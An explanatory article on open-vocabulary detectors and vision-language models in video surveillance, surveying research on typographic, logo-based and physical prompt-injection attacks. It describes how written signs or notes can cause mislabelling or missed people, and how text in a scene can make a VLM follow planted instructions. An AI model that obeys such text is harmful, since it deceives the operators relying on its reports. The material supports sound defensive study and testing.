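# Vulnerabilities of open-vocabulary and vision-language models in video surveillance analytics

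## How text-queried video analytics work

Video analytics software can draw boxes around people and vehicles in security camera footage, list matching clips, describe events in writing, and raise alarms. For years, its standard component was a neural network trained to recognize a short list of object types. Newer products also accept typed descriptions, such as "man in a red jacket carrying a ladder", and some write descriptions of the footage.

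### From a fixed list to free text

A closed-set detector finds only the object classes fixed during its training. *YOLO-World* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of COCO, a standard collection of labelled pictures with 80 categories. A detector trained on COCO can report a person, a car or a backpack, but to add "forklift", the developers must collect labelled pictures of forklifts and train it again. In such a detector, an image encoder turns the picture into numbers, a middle stage (the "neck") enriches them, and a "head" proposes boxes and scores each one for every class. The software then keeps the boxes whose score clears a threshold.

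A text-queried model scores how well any piece of text matches an image or region, so the operator can type a query instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. A security team can then search for things no developer thought of, but nobody can test every query in advance. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), a review of one widely used family of detectors, describes that family as still mostly closed-vocabulary. The difficulties it lists with adding language include ambiguous wording, hallucination (output with no basis in the image) and confidence scores that are hard to calibrate for open-ended queries. Closed-vocabulary and text-queried detectors are therefore both in use, sometimes in the same product.

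### Comparing images with text

A CLIP-style model has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input's content, and training brings an image's embedding close to that of its caption. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the original CLIP at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). At each training step, they compared every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, then adjusted both encoders to raise the similarity of matching pairs and lower that of mismatched ones.

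The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. For an image *x* and a text *t*:

$$\text{sim}(x,t)=\frac{E_{\text{image}}(x)\cdot E_{\text{text}}(t)}{\lVert E_{\text{image}}(x)\rVert\;\lVert E_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides out their lengths, so the result always lies between −1 and 1. To classify an image, the software computes this value for each of *C* candidate labels and converts the values into probabilities with a softmax:

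$$p(t_c\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,s\cdot\text{sim}(x,t_c)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}e^{\,s\cdot\text{sim}(x,t_j)}}$$

The scale *s* is learned during training. Radford and colleagues capped it at 100, and *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) uses that value in its formula for CLIP's score.

Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.27 with "delivery van" and 0.25 with "police car", the only two labels in the list. Scaling by 100 turns the gap of 0.02 into a gap of 2, and the softmax then gives 88% to the van and 12% to the police car. A small shift in the image embedding would reverse that answer. The percentages also depend on the list. If the only labels were "bicycle" and "dog", the same image would still receive probabilities that add up to 100%. Video search usually skips the softmax and ranks clips by their cosine similarity to one query.

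The wording of the text query also affects accuracy. Radford and colleagues raised accuracy by 1.3 points on ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday object photographs, by replacing bare labels with "A photo of a {label}." They also noted that the word "boxer", without context, could mean a dog or an athlete. Their best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million training images, but it did poorly at counting objects and at judging the distance to the nearest car. It also learned to recognise printed text during training, an ability that typographic attacks exploit.

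### Drawing boxes from a query

A CLIP-style model gives one embedding for a whole picture, which does not locate anything. An open-vocabulary detector scores regions instead. YOLO-World, the system of Cheng and colleagues, works in this order:

1. CLIP's text encoder turns each noun or phrase in the query into an embedding *w*.
2. The image encoder of an ordinary YOLO detector extracts features from the frame at several scales.
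3. The neck mixes the text embeddings into those features.
4. The head outputs, for each candidate region *k*, a box and an embedding *e* of the object inside it.
5. The detector scores region *k* against phrase *j*:

$$s_{k,j}=\alpha\cdot\frac{e_k\cdot w_j}{\lVert e_k\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert}+\beta$$

This is the same cosine as before, with a learned scale α and shift β. Because the query stays the same from frame to frame, the software can encode it once and then run without the text encoder. This makes the method fast enough for live video, and Cheng and colleagues report 52 frames per second on one data-centre graphics card. Without training on LVIS, a benchmark with 1,203 object categories, the detector scored 35.4 in average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 of how well it finds and labels objects.

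*Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) combines text and image more tightly. Its detector extracts features from both and uses each set to update the other over several layers. It then picks the 900 image positions whose features have the highest dot product with any word of the query. A decoder refines these candidates using the image and text again, and the dot product between each refined candidate and each word gives the scores. On COCO, the detector reached an average precision of 52.5 without any COCO training data.

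YOLO-World compresses a phrase into a single text feature. *Ref-YOLO-World* (2026) points out that this prevents it from matching attributes, positions and relations word by word. A query for a man in a red jacket beside a white van may therefore return a man in white beside a red van. Grounding DINO, by contrast, keeps a feature for every word and blocks interaction between unrelated category names.

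These detectors also differ in which pretrained components they use. YOLO-World takes its text encoder from CLIP but its image encoder from the YOLO series. The published versions of Grounding DINO use Swin for images and BERT for text, neither of which comes from CLIP. A product that accepts free text therefore does not necessarily contain CLIP's image encoder, which matters when judging whether such products will fail together. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) also describes detectors that take a reference picture instead of text, and others that name whatever they find without a query.

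### Writing an answer

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced, shows the mechanism in its simplest form. CLIP's image encoder *g* turns the image *X* into a grid of feature vectors, *Z* = *g*(*X*). A learned matrix *W* then converts each vector to the length that the language model uses for words, *H* = *W*·*Z*. The converted vectors and the user's question go into the language model as one sequence, and the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of an answer of *L* tokens is

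$$p(\text{answer}\mid \text{image},\text{question})=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p(x_i\mid \text{image},\text{question},x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Each token depends on the image, the question and everything the model has already written, so an early mistake, such as "a police officer enters", affects the rest of the description.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages, leaving the CLIP encoder unchanged throughout. They first adjusted only *W*, using 595,000 captioned images, then adjusted both *W* and the language model, using 158,000 questions and instructions with answers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats this arrangement of a frozen image encoder, a small connector and a conversational language model as a minimal template for VLMs. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) lists Flamingo, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 alongside LLaVA as models that contain a CLIP image encoder. All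 four are old, and knowing which encoders current surveillance products use depends on what vendors disclose.

Two features of the design affect security. First, the language model receives image content and the operator's instructions in one sequence, which makes physical prompt injection possible: the model may treat text in the scene as an instruction. Second, a VLM can do grounding, which means writing out the coordinates of a box around the thing a phrase names. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness in the Edge VLM*, observe that the box has no confidence score to threshold, so right and wrong answers have the same form.

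### One clip through the pipeline

Products chain these models together. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its Blueprint for Video Search and Summarization, a set of reference designs for developers, describes one chain in detail. Integrators can swap its parts, so an installed system may differ. As an example, a loading-bay camera might record a ten-second clip in which a man in a red jacket carries a ladder through a gate.

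For search, the software processes only a sample of the frames. According to NVIDIA's *RT-Embed Performance*, it takes 8 frames from each ten seconds of a live stream. At 25 frames per second, that is 8 of every 250 frames, or one every 1.25 seconds. The sampling is uniform, according to NVIDIA's *Real-Time Embedding Microservice*, so an object visible for half a second can fall between two samples.

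**Detection.** In parallel, a detector draws boxes around the man and, if its vocabulary includes ladders, the ladder. The design includes closed-set models as well as Grounding DINO. Tracking software links the boxes from frame to frame, and simple rules applied to the tracks give speed, direction and line crossings. If the detector misses the man, he has no track, so the system does not record him crossing the gate.

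**Embedding and storage.** An embedding model condenses the 8 frames into one vector. NVIDIA uses video embeddings for actions ("carrying a ladder") and separate image embeddings for object attributes ("red jacket"). The vectors are stored in an index, and later searches use them instead of the footage.

**Query and ranking.** Days later, an operator types a description. NVIDIA's *Search Performance* describes a workflow in which a language model first selects a search by clip embedding, object attribute or both. The software then embeds the query text and ranks the stored vectors by similarity. The operator can set a minimum cosine similarity and a maximum number of results; NVIDIA's benchmark used a limit of five. By default, a VLM checks the candidates against the query before the results appear.

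A vision-language model (VLM) can caption a live stream as it arrives, using sampled frames. NVIDIA's *How Vision Language Models Generate Real-Time Natural Language Descriptions from Live Video* describes using these captions for search, summaries and alerts. The same VLM can raise alerts directly. Alternatively, a detector and its rules raise them, and a VLM then reviews the matching video segment and marks each alert as confirmed, rejected or unverified.

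| Step | What decides | Can a later step or a person correct an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Frame sampling | A setting, no model | Yes, if someone reprocesses the recording before it expires |
| Detection | Closed-set or open-vocabulary detector | A false box, yes. A missed person, only if the embedding or caption branch picks him up |
| Embedding and storage | Embedding model | Only by indexing the footage again, preferably with a different model |
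| Query | Language model and text encoder | Yes, the operator can rephrase |
| Ranking | Cosine similarity, threshold, result limit | Partly, with a lower threshold or a longer list |
| Check of results | VLM | It can remove false matches, but cannot restore clips that the ranking left out |
| Written description | VLM | Yes, if a person compares the text with the footage |
| Alert | Detector and rules, or VLM | A false alarm, yes. An alarm that never went off gives nobody a reason to check |

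As the table shows, false positives get a second check, but most misses do not. One reason is that running a VLM on every frame is slow and expensive. NVIDIA therefore recommends that lightweight detectors or embedding models process the stream continuously and call the VLM only for the events they flag. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed then has to fool only the lightweight model, because the stronger VLM never receives unflagged clips, while an attacker who wants to cause a false alarm may have to fool both.

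The recording of a badly indexed clip still exists, and NVIDIA lets operators filter by date, time and video name without relying on the query's embedding. These filters help an investigator who already knows that something happened at the gate on Tuesday morning, but they are little help to one searching hundreds of cameras for a man in a red jacket, because the search ranks a clip with a misleading vector far down the list and shows only the first few results on the screen.

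### The vocabulary of attacks

Researchers classify attacks first by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each change to the image would alter the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the outputs, or nothing at all. Huang and colleagues divide black-box attacks into two kinds. In the first, the attacker sends the target many queries and learns from the outputs, which uses a lot of resources and looks suspicious. In the second, the attacker develops the attack on a different model he has, called a surrogate, and uses it unchanged against the target. If the attack works on the target, it is said to transfer. Some studies use several surrogates together, and if the target is among them, the test counts as white-box.

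Commercial products don't always fit neatly into the white-box or black-box category. The weights of CLIP, YOLO-World, Grounding DINO and LLaVA are public, and a vendor may keep its own software secret while using a public encoder. An attacker who guesses the encoder correctly has white-box knowledge of it and black-box knowledge of the rest of the product.

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attack causes the error it aims at. Each study defines the error for itself, and the definitions change the numbers a great deal. A first complication is that any object held in front of a person hides part of that person, so a plain grey square will defeat a detector some of the time. Liang and colleagues therefore count only the set *G* of images in which the model still finds the person behind a grey square of the same size:

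$$\text{cASR}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}f_i$$

Here *f* is 1 if the model fails when the grey square is replaced with the adversarial patch, a pattern computed to make the model err, and 0 otherwise. In an invented example, a detector fails on 20 of 100 images with the grey square, and on those 20 plus 40 more with the patch. The patch's ordinary success rate is 60%. Its conditional rate counts only the 80 images on which the detector did not fail with the grey square, so it is 40 out of 80, or 50%.

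The standard for a correct box matters even more. Liang and colleagues normally accept a box if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. When they raised this threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the same patch's success rate against Qwen3-VL-2B, a small VLM, rose from 20.1% to 95.6%. The model still drew boxes roughly where the person stood, but not accurately enough for the stricter test. The lower figure is more relevant to a security team that only needs to know that someone is there. Success rates from different papers cannot be compared without checking such details.

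### Changing the image and changing the scene

A digital attack alters the image after the camera has captured it. Huang and colleagues, for example, compute a single faint pattern that they can add to any picture to mislead CLIP encoders. To use such a pattern against a surveillance system, an attacker must alter the footage before it reaches the model, through the camera's software, the network, the recorder or an upload page that accepts outside clips. Ordinary computer security applies to these access points. NVIDIA tells customers to run its software on a trusted, isolated network, and leaves authentication, encryption and access control to the surrounding infrastructure.

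A physical attack changes the scene in front of the camera, for example with a word on a sign, a logo on a jacket or a printed patch on a shirt. The attacker needs to be in view but does not need access to the video stream, so securing the network does not prevent the attack. However, the attacker has less control over how the object appears in the video. The camera may record it from far away, at an angle, in poor light or on creased cloth, and compression may then remove fine detail. Large, legible words tolerate these conditions better than patterns that depend on exact pixel values.

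Much of the research falls between the two. Researchers often paste a patch into a photograph digitally and vary its angle and brightness to imitate real conditions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they did this. The word "physical" in their title refers to the attack they have in mind, and they did not print or film anything. Such a test can show a model's weakness and how the model compares with others, but not how often an attack with a real shirt in front of a real camera would succeed. Liang and colleagues' attacks were also all white-box. Someone who walks past a vendor's closed system usually has neither the video stream nor the full model weights, so the studies closest to that situation are the ones that print the object, film it, and test it on a model the attacker could not inspect.

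## Experiments with misleading words and logos

An attacker can carry out a typographic attack with only a pen and paper, without a copy of the model. If someone sticks a note with the word "taxi" beside a clock, a CLIP-style model may label a photograph of the scene "taxi", even though a person who reads the note still sees a clock.

### Why a written word can pass for the object

Training pulls an image's embedding towards its caption's embedding, using any features that help. If a web page shows a book cover and the caption repeats the title, the model can match the image to the caption by recognising the printed letters, without learning what a book looks like.

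In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) measured how often web data allow this shortcut. They ran text-recognition software on nearly 2 billion image-caption pairs from LAION-2B, a public collection used to train many open CLIP-style models. About 55% of the images contained text, and about 60% of the captions for those images repeated at least one visible word exactly. Across the whole collection, 15% of caption words also appeared in the image, or 30% counting near matches, which allow for letters the software misread.

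OpenAI's CLIP places both photographs of taxis and pictures of the word "taxi" close to the text embedding of "taxi". Lin and colleagues tested this with images that showed a single word on a blank background. CLIP gave these images an average similarity of 0.317 with the word they showed, about the same as the 0.322 that web images without any text scored with their own captions. The 0.322 is probably high, because the web images came from LAION, whose makers had already discarded pairs that scored below 0.28.

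Painting out the text in real web images lowered their average similarity to their captions from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting out random areas of similar shape lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the loss came from the missing words rather than from damage to the picture.

To find the cause, Lin and colleagues trained new models on different sets of 3 million image-caption pairs, using the same encoder type and settings. In one set, every image contained text, but the captions repeated none of it. The model trained on this set reached 13.2% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as one trained on a random sample (13.1%). When every word of every caption also appeared in the image, accuracy fell to 1.3%. The harm to object recognition therefore came almost entirely from captions repeating the text, rather than from the text itself. In a larger run, they removed every image with detectable text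 and trained on the remaining 107 million high-scoring pairs. That model gave single-word pictures a similarity of only 0.163, but it was also less accurate in general.

A bias toward visible text can spread from one model to another. LAION's makers used OpenAI's CLIP to choose which image-caption pairs to keep, and CLIP gives high scores to pairs in which the caption repeats text visible in the image. A later model trained on LAION-2B gave pictures of single words an average similarity of 0.368, higher than CLIP's average.

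Researchers knew of the effect before they had this explanation. Goh, Cammarata and colleagues reported in 2021 that when they attached handwritten labels to objects, CLIP named the objects after the labels, as Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) recount in *Not What You Asked For*. In 2022, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau tried to separate the embedding's information about written words from the rest by training a projection, a mathematical operation on the embedding.

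According to Iranmanesh and Liu, Hufe and colleagues traced the effect of misleading words in 2025 to a small set of attention heads in the encoder's later layers. Attention heads are components that pass information between parts of the image, and these ones copy information about text into the summary vector that becomes the embedding. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) extracted similar "typographic circuits" from five encoders of different sizes, all trained on LAION-2B, using 1,280 images and less than a minute of computing for each. If a few components cause most of the effect, engineers can try to switch them off, as some defences do.

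### A worked example

In an invented example, a photograph of a clock has a similarity of 0.27 with the label "clock" and 0.23 with "taxi". With only these two labels and CLIP's scale of 100, the softmax gives "clock" about 98%. Putting a note with the word "taxi" beside the clock raises the similarity with "taxi" to 0.29. The similarity with "clock" stays at 0.27, so "taxi" now gets about 88%.

The clock is as recognisable as before, but the image now matches "taxi" better than "clock". Video search ranks images for one query at a time, so in this simple case the word creates a false match without hiding the clock. An operator who searches for "taxi" will now find the clock, perhaps above real taxis, and a search for "clock" will still find it because its score for that query is still 0.27.

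A real word in an image may both raise the score for the wrong label and lower the score for the right description. Lin and colleagues found that removing the text from some images made them match their captions better, so even unrelated writing can lower the right description's score. But most of the experiments below make the model choose between labels, so they show how often it picks the wrong one, not whether the right query would still have found the image.

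The small gaps in the example are realistic. Iranmanesh and Liu recorded CLIP's scores for objects in simulated rooms. The object named in the query scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and all other objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25.

### Handwritten notes in real photographs

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test with real handwriting. Nine people with nine different phones took 1,162 photographs in homes, shops and streets. Each photograph shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word or short phrase. The set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words, compared with 100 of each in the largest earlier collection.

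The researchers made two more versions of every photograph. In one, they covered the word with the colour of the note, leaving the note blank. In the other, they put the word back digitally in a standard typeface. Comparing the three versions separates the effect of the word from that of the scene, and the effect of handwriting from that of digital text.

They then tested 99 CLIP-style models. Each model chose between two labels, the object and the written word, so every error means the model chose the word. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. Average accuracy was about 26 percentage points lower with the handwritten word than without it, and about 36 points lower with the digital one.

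The average understates the effect on well-trained models. In the full results, listed in the preprint of *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), the accuracy of 13 models trained on little data changes by less than 2 points. These models are also the least accurate on the photographs without writing, at 73% to 91%, and have probably not learned to recognise words. The other 86 models lose about 30 points on average.

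| Model | Word covered | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| CLIP-style, LAION-2B (ViT-B-16) | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B-16) | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
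| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

*Share of photographs in which the model chose the object over the written word, from Westerhoff and colleagues. The first three rows are CLIP-style models and the rest are VLMs.*

The OpenAI encoder in the first row chose the handwritten word in about two thirds of the photographs. A closely related OpenAI encoder (ViT-L-14) had similar accuracy on SCAM and two older sets of photographs: 40% on SCAM, 40% on a set of 110, and 37% on a set of 1,000.

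**Training data.** The clearest comparison uses CommonPool, a large pool of web images and captions. One type of encoder scored 88.7% on the handwritten set when trained on an unfiltered version of the pool, but 71.2% when the developers had first used OpenAI's CLIP to keep the pairs whose image and caption it rated most similar. The two models scored almost the same on the photographs without writing (98.0% and 98.5%). With a larger encoder and more data, the same filter lowered the handwritten score from 74.7% to 57.6%, again about 17 points. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that the filter appears to pass CLIP's weakness on to new models, which agrees with what Lin and colleagues found in LAION. A vendor could therefore train its own encoder from scratch and still end up with this weakness.

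Other comparisons of training data are harder to interpret. The encoder trained on LAION-2B scored 69.2%, far below the one trained on unfiltered CommonPool. But judging by the models' names, the LAION encoder saw about 34 billion training samples and the CommonPool encoder about 1 billion. Longer training gives a model more chance to learn to recognise words, so it may explain some of the difference.

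**Choice of encoder.** SigLIP is a CLIP-style model whose training judges each image-text pair separately, whereas CLIP compares all the pairs in a batch. When trained on the same data, SigLIP encoders averaged 75.8% accuracy and CLIP encoders 69.0%. Encoders that cut the image into smaller tiles were less accurate. One encoder scored 74.7% with tiles 32 pixels wide, and an otherwise similar one scored 69.2% with tiles 16 pixels wide. Smaller tiles preserve finer detail, which presumably includes the shapes of letters. Across all 99 models, the number of parameters showed no clear relation to accuracy. The models chose the word on the note more often when the note covered more of the picture.

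**Larger language models.** *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) had already confirmed typographic attacks on well-known commercial and open-source VLMs, with a performance loss of 42% before countermeasures. Westerhoff and colleagues tested 12 VLMs by asking what the image showed and offering the object and the written word as possible answers. The LLaVA models are useful to compare because they all contain the OpenAI encoder from the first row of the table. Handwritten words lowered LLaVA's score by 41 points with a 13-billion-parameter language model, but by only 14 points with a 34-billion-parameter one. The encoder was equally vulnerable in both cases, so the larger language model must have made better use of its output. An embedding that is misleading when software compares it with two labels can still contain enough information for a language model to tell a clock from a note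 beside it.

Larger models are not necessarily more robust. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, lost 28 points, twice as many as the largest LLaVA. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers replaced LLaVA's encoder with one that had done better in their test, leaving the language model and training unchanged. Robustness did not clearly improve, and general performance fell. A buyer therefore cannot predict a complete VLM's behavior from its encoder's score.

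GPT-4o lost only 3 points and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8. Both have newer successors, so these figures are weak evidence about the best VLMs now available. The test also restricted the answers, so a model could not say "a clock with a note beside it", which would have been correct and more useful to a guard. An open question might produce fewer or different errors, and the researchers list their simple prompts as a limitation.

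**Handwritten and digital text.** Most studies of typographic attacks paste text into existing pictures, so their results may differ from those with real handwriting. Among CLIP-style models with at least 90% accuracy on the photographs without writing, the handwritten and digital words had the same outcome in about 85% of cases. In most of the remaining cases, only the digital word fooled the model, so tests with pasted text overestimate how well handwritten attacks work on these models. For VLMs, the two versions had the same outcome in about 81% of cases, and the handwritten word was slightly more effective overall.

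### Varying the words

*Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) examined attacks on sets of images. It argued that repeating one text across a set is not the most dangerous approach, because a gatekeeper who checks the images would notice the repetition. If an attacker has to use a different text each time, success depends more on how similar each text is to the image it appears in.

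This affects how to interpret success rates measured on single images. A study that tries one strong word on thousands of images measures an attack that a reviewer could learn to recognise, and possibly filter out, after the first few cases. Camera networks also record the same person many times, so a repeated word would leave a pattern in the index. The study did not establish why some texts push a model towards errors that the attacker did not choose. The text may distract the model through its meaning or only through its appearance. This gap is important for evasion, because someone who wants to avoid a match for one description does not care which wrong answer the system gives.

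### Logos, misspellings and other web artefacts

A filter that looks for class names would catch the notes in SCAM but miss many of the images that Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) studied in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*. They started from the idea that web data contain other accidental associations besides the one between a thing and its written name. Advertising and branding fill the web with logos, symbols and slogans, and a model may connect these with whatever usually appears near them.

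The researchers collected about 87,000 candidate artefacts from a public set of web images and sorted them into three groups: text that does not spell the target class, graphics that contain text, and graphics without text. They removed any text that matched a class name. They then digitally inserted the candidates into pictures of other classes, kept those that most often made the model predict the target class, and tested these on a separate set of pictures. The five tasks were to identify the gender and age group of a face, whether the person was smiling, the model of an aircraft, and the country where a photograph was taken.

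Like Liang and colleagues with their grey square, they counted only pictures that the model still classified correctly when a plain mask replaced the artefact. The best artefacts succeeded up to 90% of the time on their own, and some combinations of text and a graphic came close to 100%. Text worked best, then graphics with text, then graphics without. Because the artefacts were selected and their positions in the picture tuned, these rates describe what a determined attacker could achieve, not how often an ordinary logo in a street scene causes an error.

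Many of the effective artefacts had an understandable link to the target. The texts included misspellings and near-homophones of the class name. Brown logos and animal symbols moved the model's answer towards brown hair, and medical symbols moved it towards old age. The artefacts also raised the model's confidence in the wrong class, so a minimum confidence threshold would not reliably screen out these errors.

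Artefacts found on one model kept up to 90% effectiveness on another. Effectiveness dropped most on SigLIP, but success rates remained substantial. Since these encoders had different weights, they probably learned the same associations from similar web data. Training on DataComp, a more carefully filtered collection, made only a slight difference. Qraitem and colleagues point out that its filters select for image quality and relevance and do not specifically remove logos or text.

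The study seems to contradict SCAM on whether encoder size matters. Qraitem and colleagues report that larger encoders are more vulnerable to text, while Westerhoff and colleagues found no relation. Qraitem and colleagues compared three encoder types, from ViT-B-32 to ViT-L-14. In SCAM, the accuracies of those same types, trained on LAION-2B, also fall with size, from 74.7% to 69.2% to 62.5%. The only exception is a much larger encoder, ViT-bigG-14, which scored 70.9%. The three types also have progressively smaller tiles, so neither study shows whether network size or tile size is responsible.

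The face tasks are the most relevant to surveillance because an operator might type an age or gender into a search. But the images show faces at close range, while a security camera often records a whole person from across a car park. The researchers also inserted every artefact digitally, each a tenth of the size of the image, and did not film anyone wearing a logo.

### From photographs to camera footage

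Iranmanesh and Liu studied a household robot in a simulated home, but its processing steps come closest to those of a surveillance product. A detector draws boxes around objects, and CLIP compares the image inside each box with the name of the object the robot has to fetch. If the best match reaches a similarity of 0.28, the software gives that box the name and stores it in a map. A surveillance search for "person with a ladder" can follow the same steps, with an index in place of the map.

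The researchers placed stickers with the name of the target object in the rooms. They used only the 59 of 1,199 tasks in which the robot would otherwise have picked up the right object and carried it to its destination. With the stickers, the robot picked up something else in 40 of them (68%). If the 59 tasks are treated as a sample of other possible tasks, the 95% interval for this rate is roughly 55% to 78%. The robot viewed the stickers from varying angles and distances, but the researchers had set up each room so that it came across the sticker before the real object, which favours the attack.

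Several details also apply to cameras. In 3 of the 40 cases, the sticker was partly hidden behind another object and fell within that object's bounding box, and CLIP named the object in front after the sticker. A person who walks past a poster or a shop sign could get a wrong label in the same way, even without an attacker. Stickers and real targets scored in the same range, so a threshold high enough to reject the stickers would also have rejected the targets. The error persisted because the robot acted on the stored name without checking it again. An index of embeddings carries a similar risk when later searches rely on the vectors alone, although NVIDIA's design, for example, has a VLM check the candidates by default.

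In the other 19 tasks the stickers had no effect, and their scores never reached 0.28. Iranmanesh and Liu attribute this to viewing angle, obstruction and the way the box cut off the text. These conditions are common in security footage and will often protect a system by accident, but they protect less well against false matches than against evasion. Someone walking across a camera's view appears in many frames, and one frame with a readable word may be enough for the system to store a wrong label. To avoid being found, a person would need the effect to hold in nearly every frame the software processes.

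How much of the box the text fills probably matters more than how much of the whole frame it fills. SCAM found larger effects from larger notes. Writing across the back of a jacket is tiny in a view of a car park but can fill much of a box around the wearer. A product that compares boxes with text is therefore likely to be more vulnerable than one that computes a single embedding for the whole frame. None of the studies has tested this directly.

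In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) tested six recent VLMs on 300 images, each containing two overlapping texts, one in thin outlines and the other in broad, soft shading. At 64 by 64 pixels, neither the ten human participants nor any model could transcribe the outlined text, but the models still transcribed the shaded text correctly in 94% to 100% of cases. A blurred or distant view can thus make fine print harmless while bold lettering remains effective. The study measured only transcription of text that filled the image. It did not test whether a word changed how the models described a person or object next to it, and it did not use moving subjects or video compression.

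At 512 by 512 pixels, the same models usually transcribed the outlined text but almost never the shaded text, while people could read both. The words a human reviewer notices in a frame are therefore an imperfect guide to which words will affect the model.

The benchmarks also differ from real use in their choice of labels. In SCAM, the written word is always one of two possible answers. An operator's query may have nothing to do with the words in the scene, and then a word can only distract the model in the general way that Lin and colleagues observed. However, writing in security footage is often true, and a system that ignored all text would lose useful evidence. Most vehicles marked "police" belong to the police, and most people in a jacket marked "security" work as guards. A false uniform deceives people too, so a fair test has to compare the software with a guard who sees the same picture.

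None of these studies measured typographic attacks on an open-vocabulary detector such as YOLO-World or Grounding DINO. Iranmanesh and Liu state that their robot's detector is not vulnerable to written words because of its design, but they report no experiment to support this. The argument is plausible for detectors whose image encoder did not learn from captions that repeat visible text. It is weaker for detectors that take their image encoder from CLIP, and training on captioned web images could teach any detector some of the same associations between visible text and captions.

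The studies also did not test ordinary queries for people or vehicles in camera footage. SCAM uses mostly household and street objects, Qraitem and colleagues use faces and aircraft, and the robot fetches household goods. The 26-point drop is therefore good evidence that CLIP-style encoders have this weakness, but it cannot be used to estimate the error rate at a gate or in a car park.

A buyer or an integrator can measure that rate using the design of SCAM. The same person or vehicle passes the installed camera several times, with a blank sign and with written ones, at the distances and in the lighting found at the site. The test should record separately whether the system returns the clip for a wrong query and whether it still returns the clip for the right one, because neither result can be inferred from the other. It should also include signs and uniforms already on the site, since these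 will affect far more footage than any attacker.

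## Experiments with written instructions in the scene

A written instruction in the scene can change a model's answer without affecting what it recognises, whereas a misleading label changes what the model takes an object to be. Suppose an operator has asked a VLM to describe anyone who enters the loading bay, and a man carries a ladder through the gate, past a sign that tells the model what to report. The model may recognise the man, the ladder and the gate, and still write that nobody came in.

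This attack, called physical prompt injection, affects the stages of a product in which a VLM writes text, namely captioning, checking search results and reviewing alerts. CLIP-style models and object detectors produce only scores and boxes, so they cannot carry out an instruction, but the words on the sign can still cause the labelling errors described earlier.

### How a sign becomes part of the prompt

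A VLM's language model receives the picture and the operator's question as one sequence, so anyone in front of the camera controls part of its input. Nothing in the design forces the model to treat the question as an instruction and the picture as evidence. *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to training the model to predict the next token in the same way with or without an image, which blurs the boundary between visual and textual tokens. Developers can also train the model to give the operator's words priority, but this learned tendency can fail.

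*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes two attacks. In the first, the attacker alters the task instruction before it reaches the model, for example through a compromised task queue. In the second, the attacker leaves the instruction unchanged and places text where the robot will read it. Checking prompts for tampering would not detect the second attack.

A small experiment in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest demonstration that the meaning of the text matters. The researchers gave four commercial models a name and asked them to count the traffic lights in a street scene, then added a conflicting instruction to the picture. All four models followed the instruction when it addressed them by that name, but did the original task when it addressed a different name. The two pictures differed by one word,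 so poor recognition of the traffic lights is unlikely to explain the difference in behavior.

Models that are better at following instructions may be easier to attack with instructions written in the scene. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) compared open models of different sizes on a picture of a tiger with added text, and the larger ones generally followed the embedded instructions more readily. By contrast, Westerhoff and colleagues found that a larger language model made LLaVA more robust to misleading labels. A model upgrade could therefore reduce one weakness and increase the other, although a preliminary test on one picture is weak evidence for a general rule.

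### An attacker who knows the question

In *SceneTAP* (2024, published at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2025), Cao, Xing and colleagues studied text that looks as if it belongs in the scene. They gave GPT-4o an image, a question about it and the correct answer, and had it plan a plausible wrong answer to write into the picture. An image generator then drew the text onto a surface such as a wall or a sign. Most of the texts were false answers rather than commands, so the study falls between typographic attacks and prompt injection.

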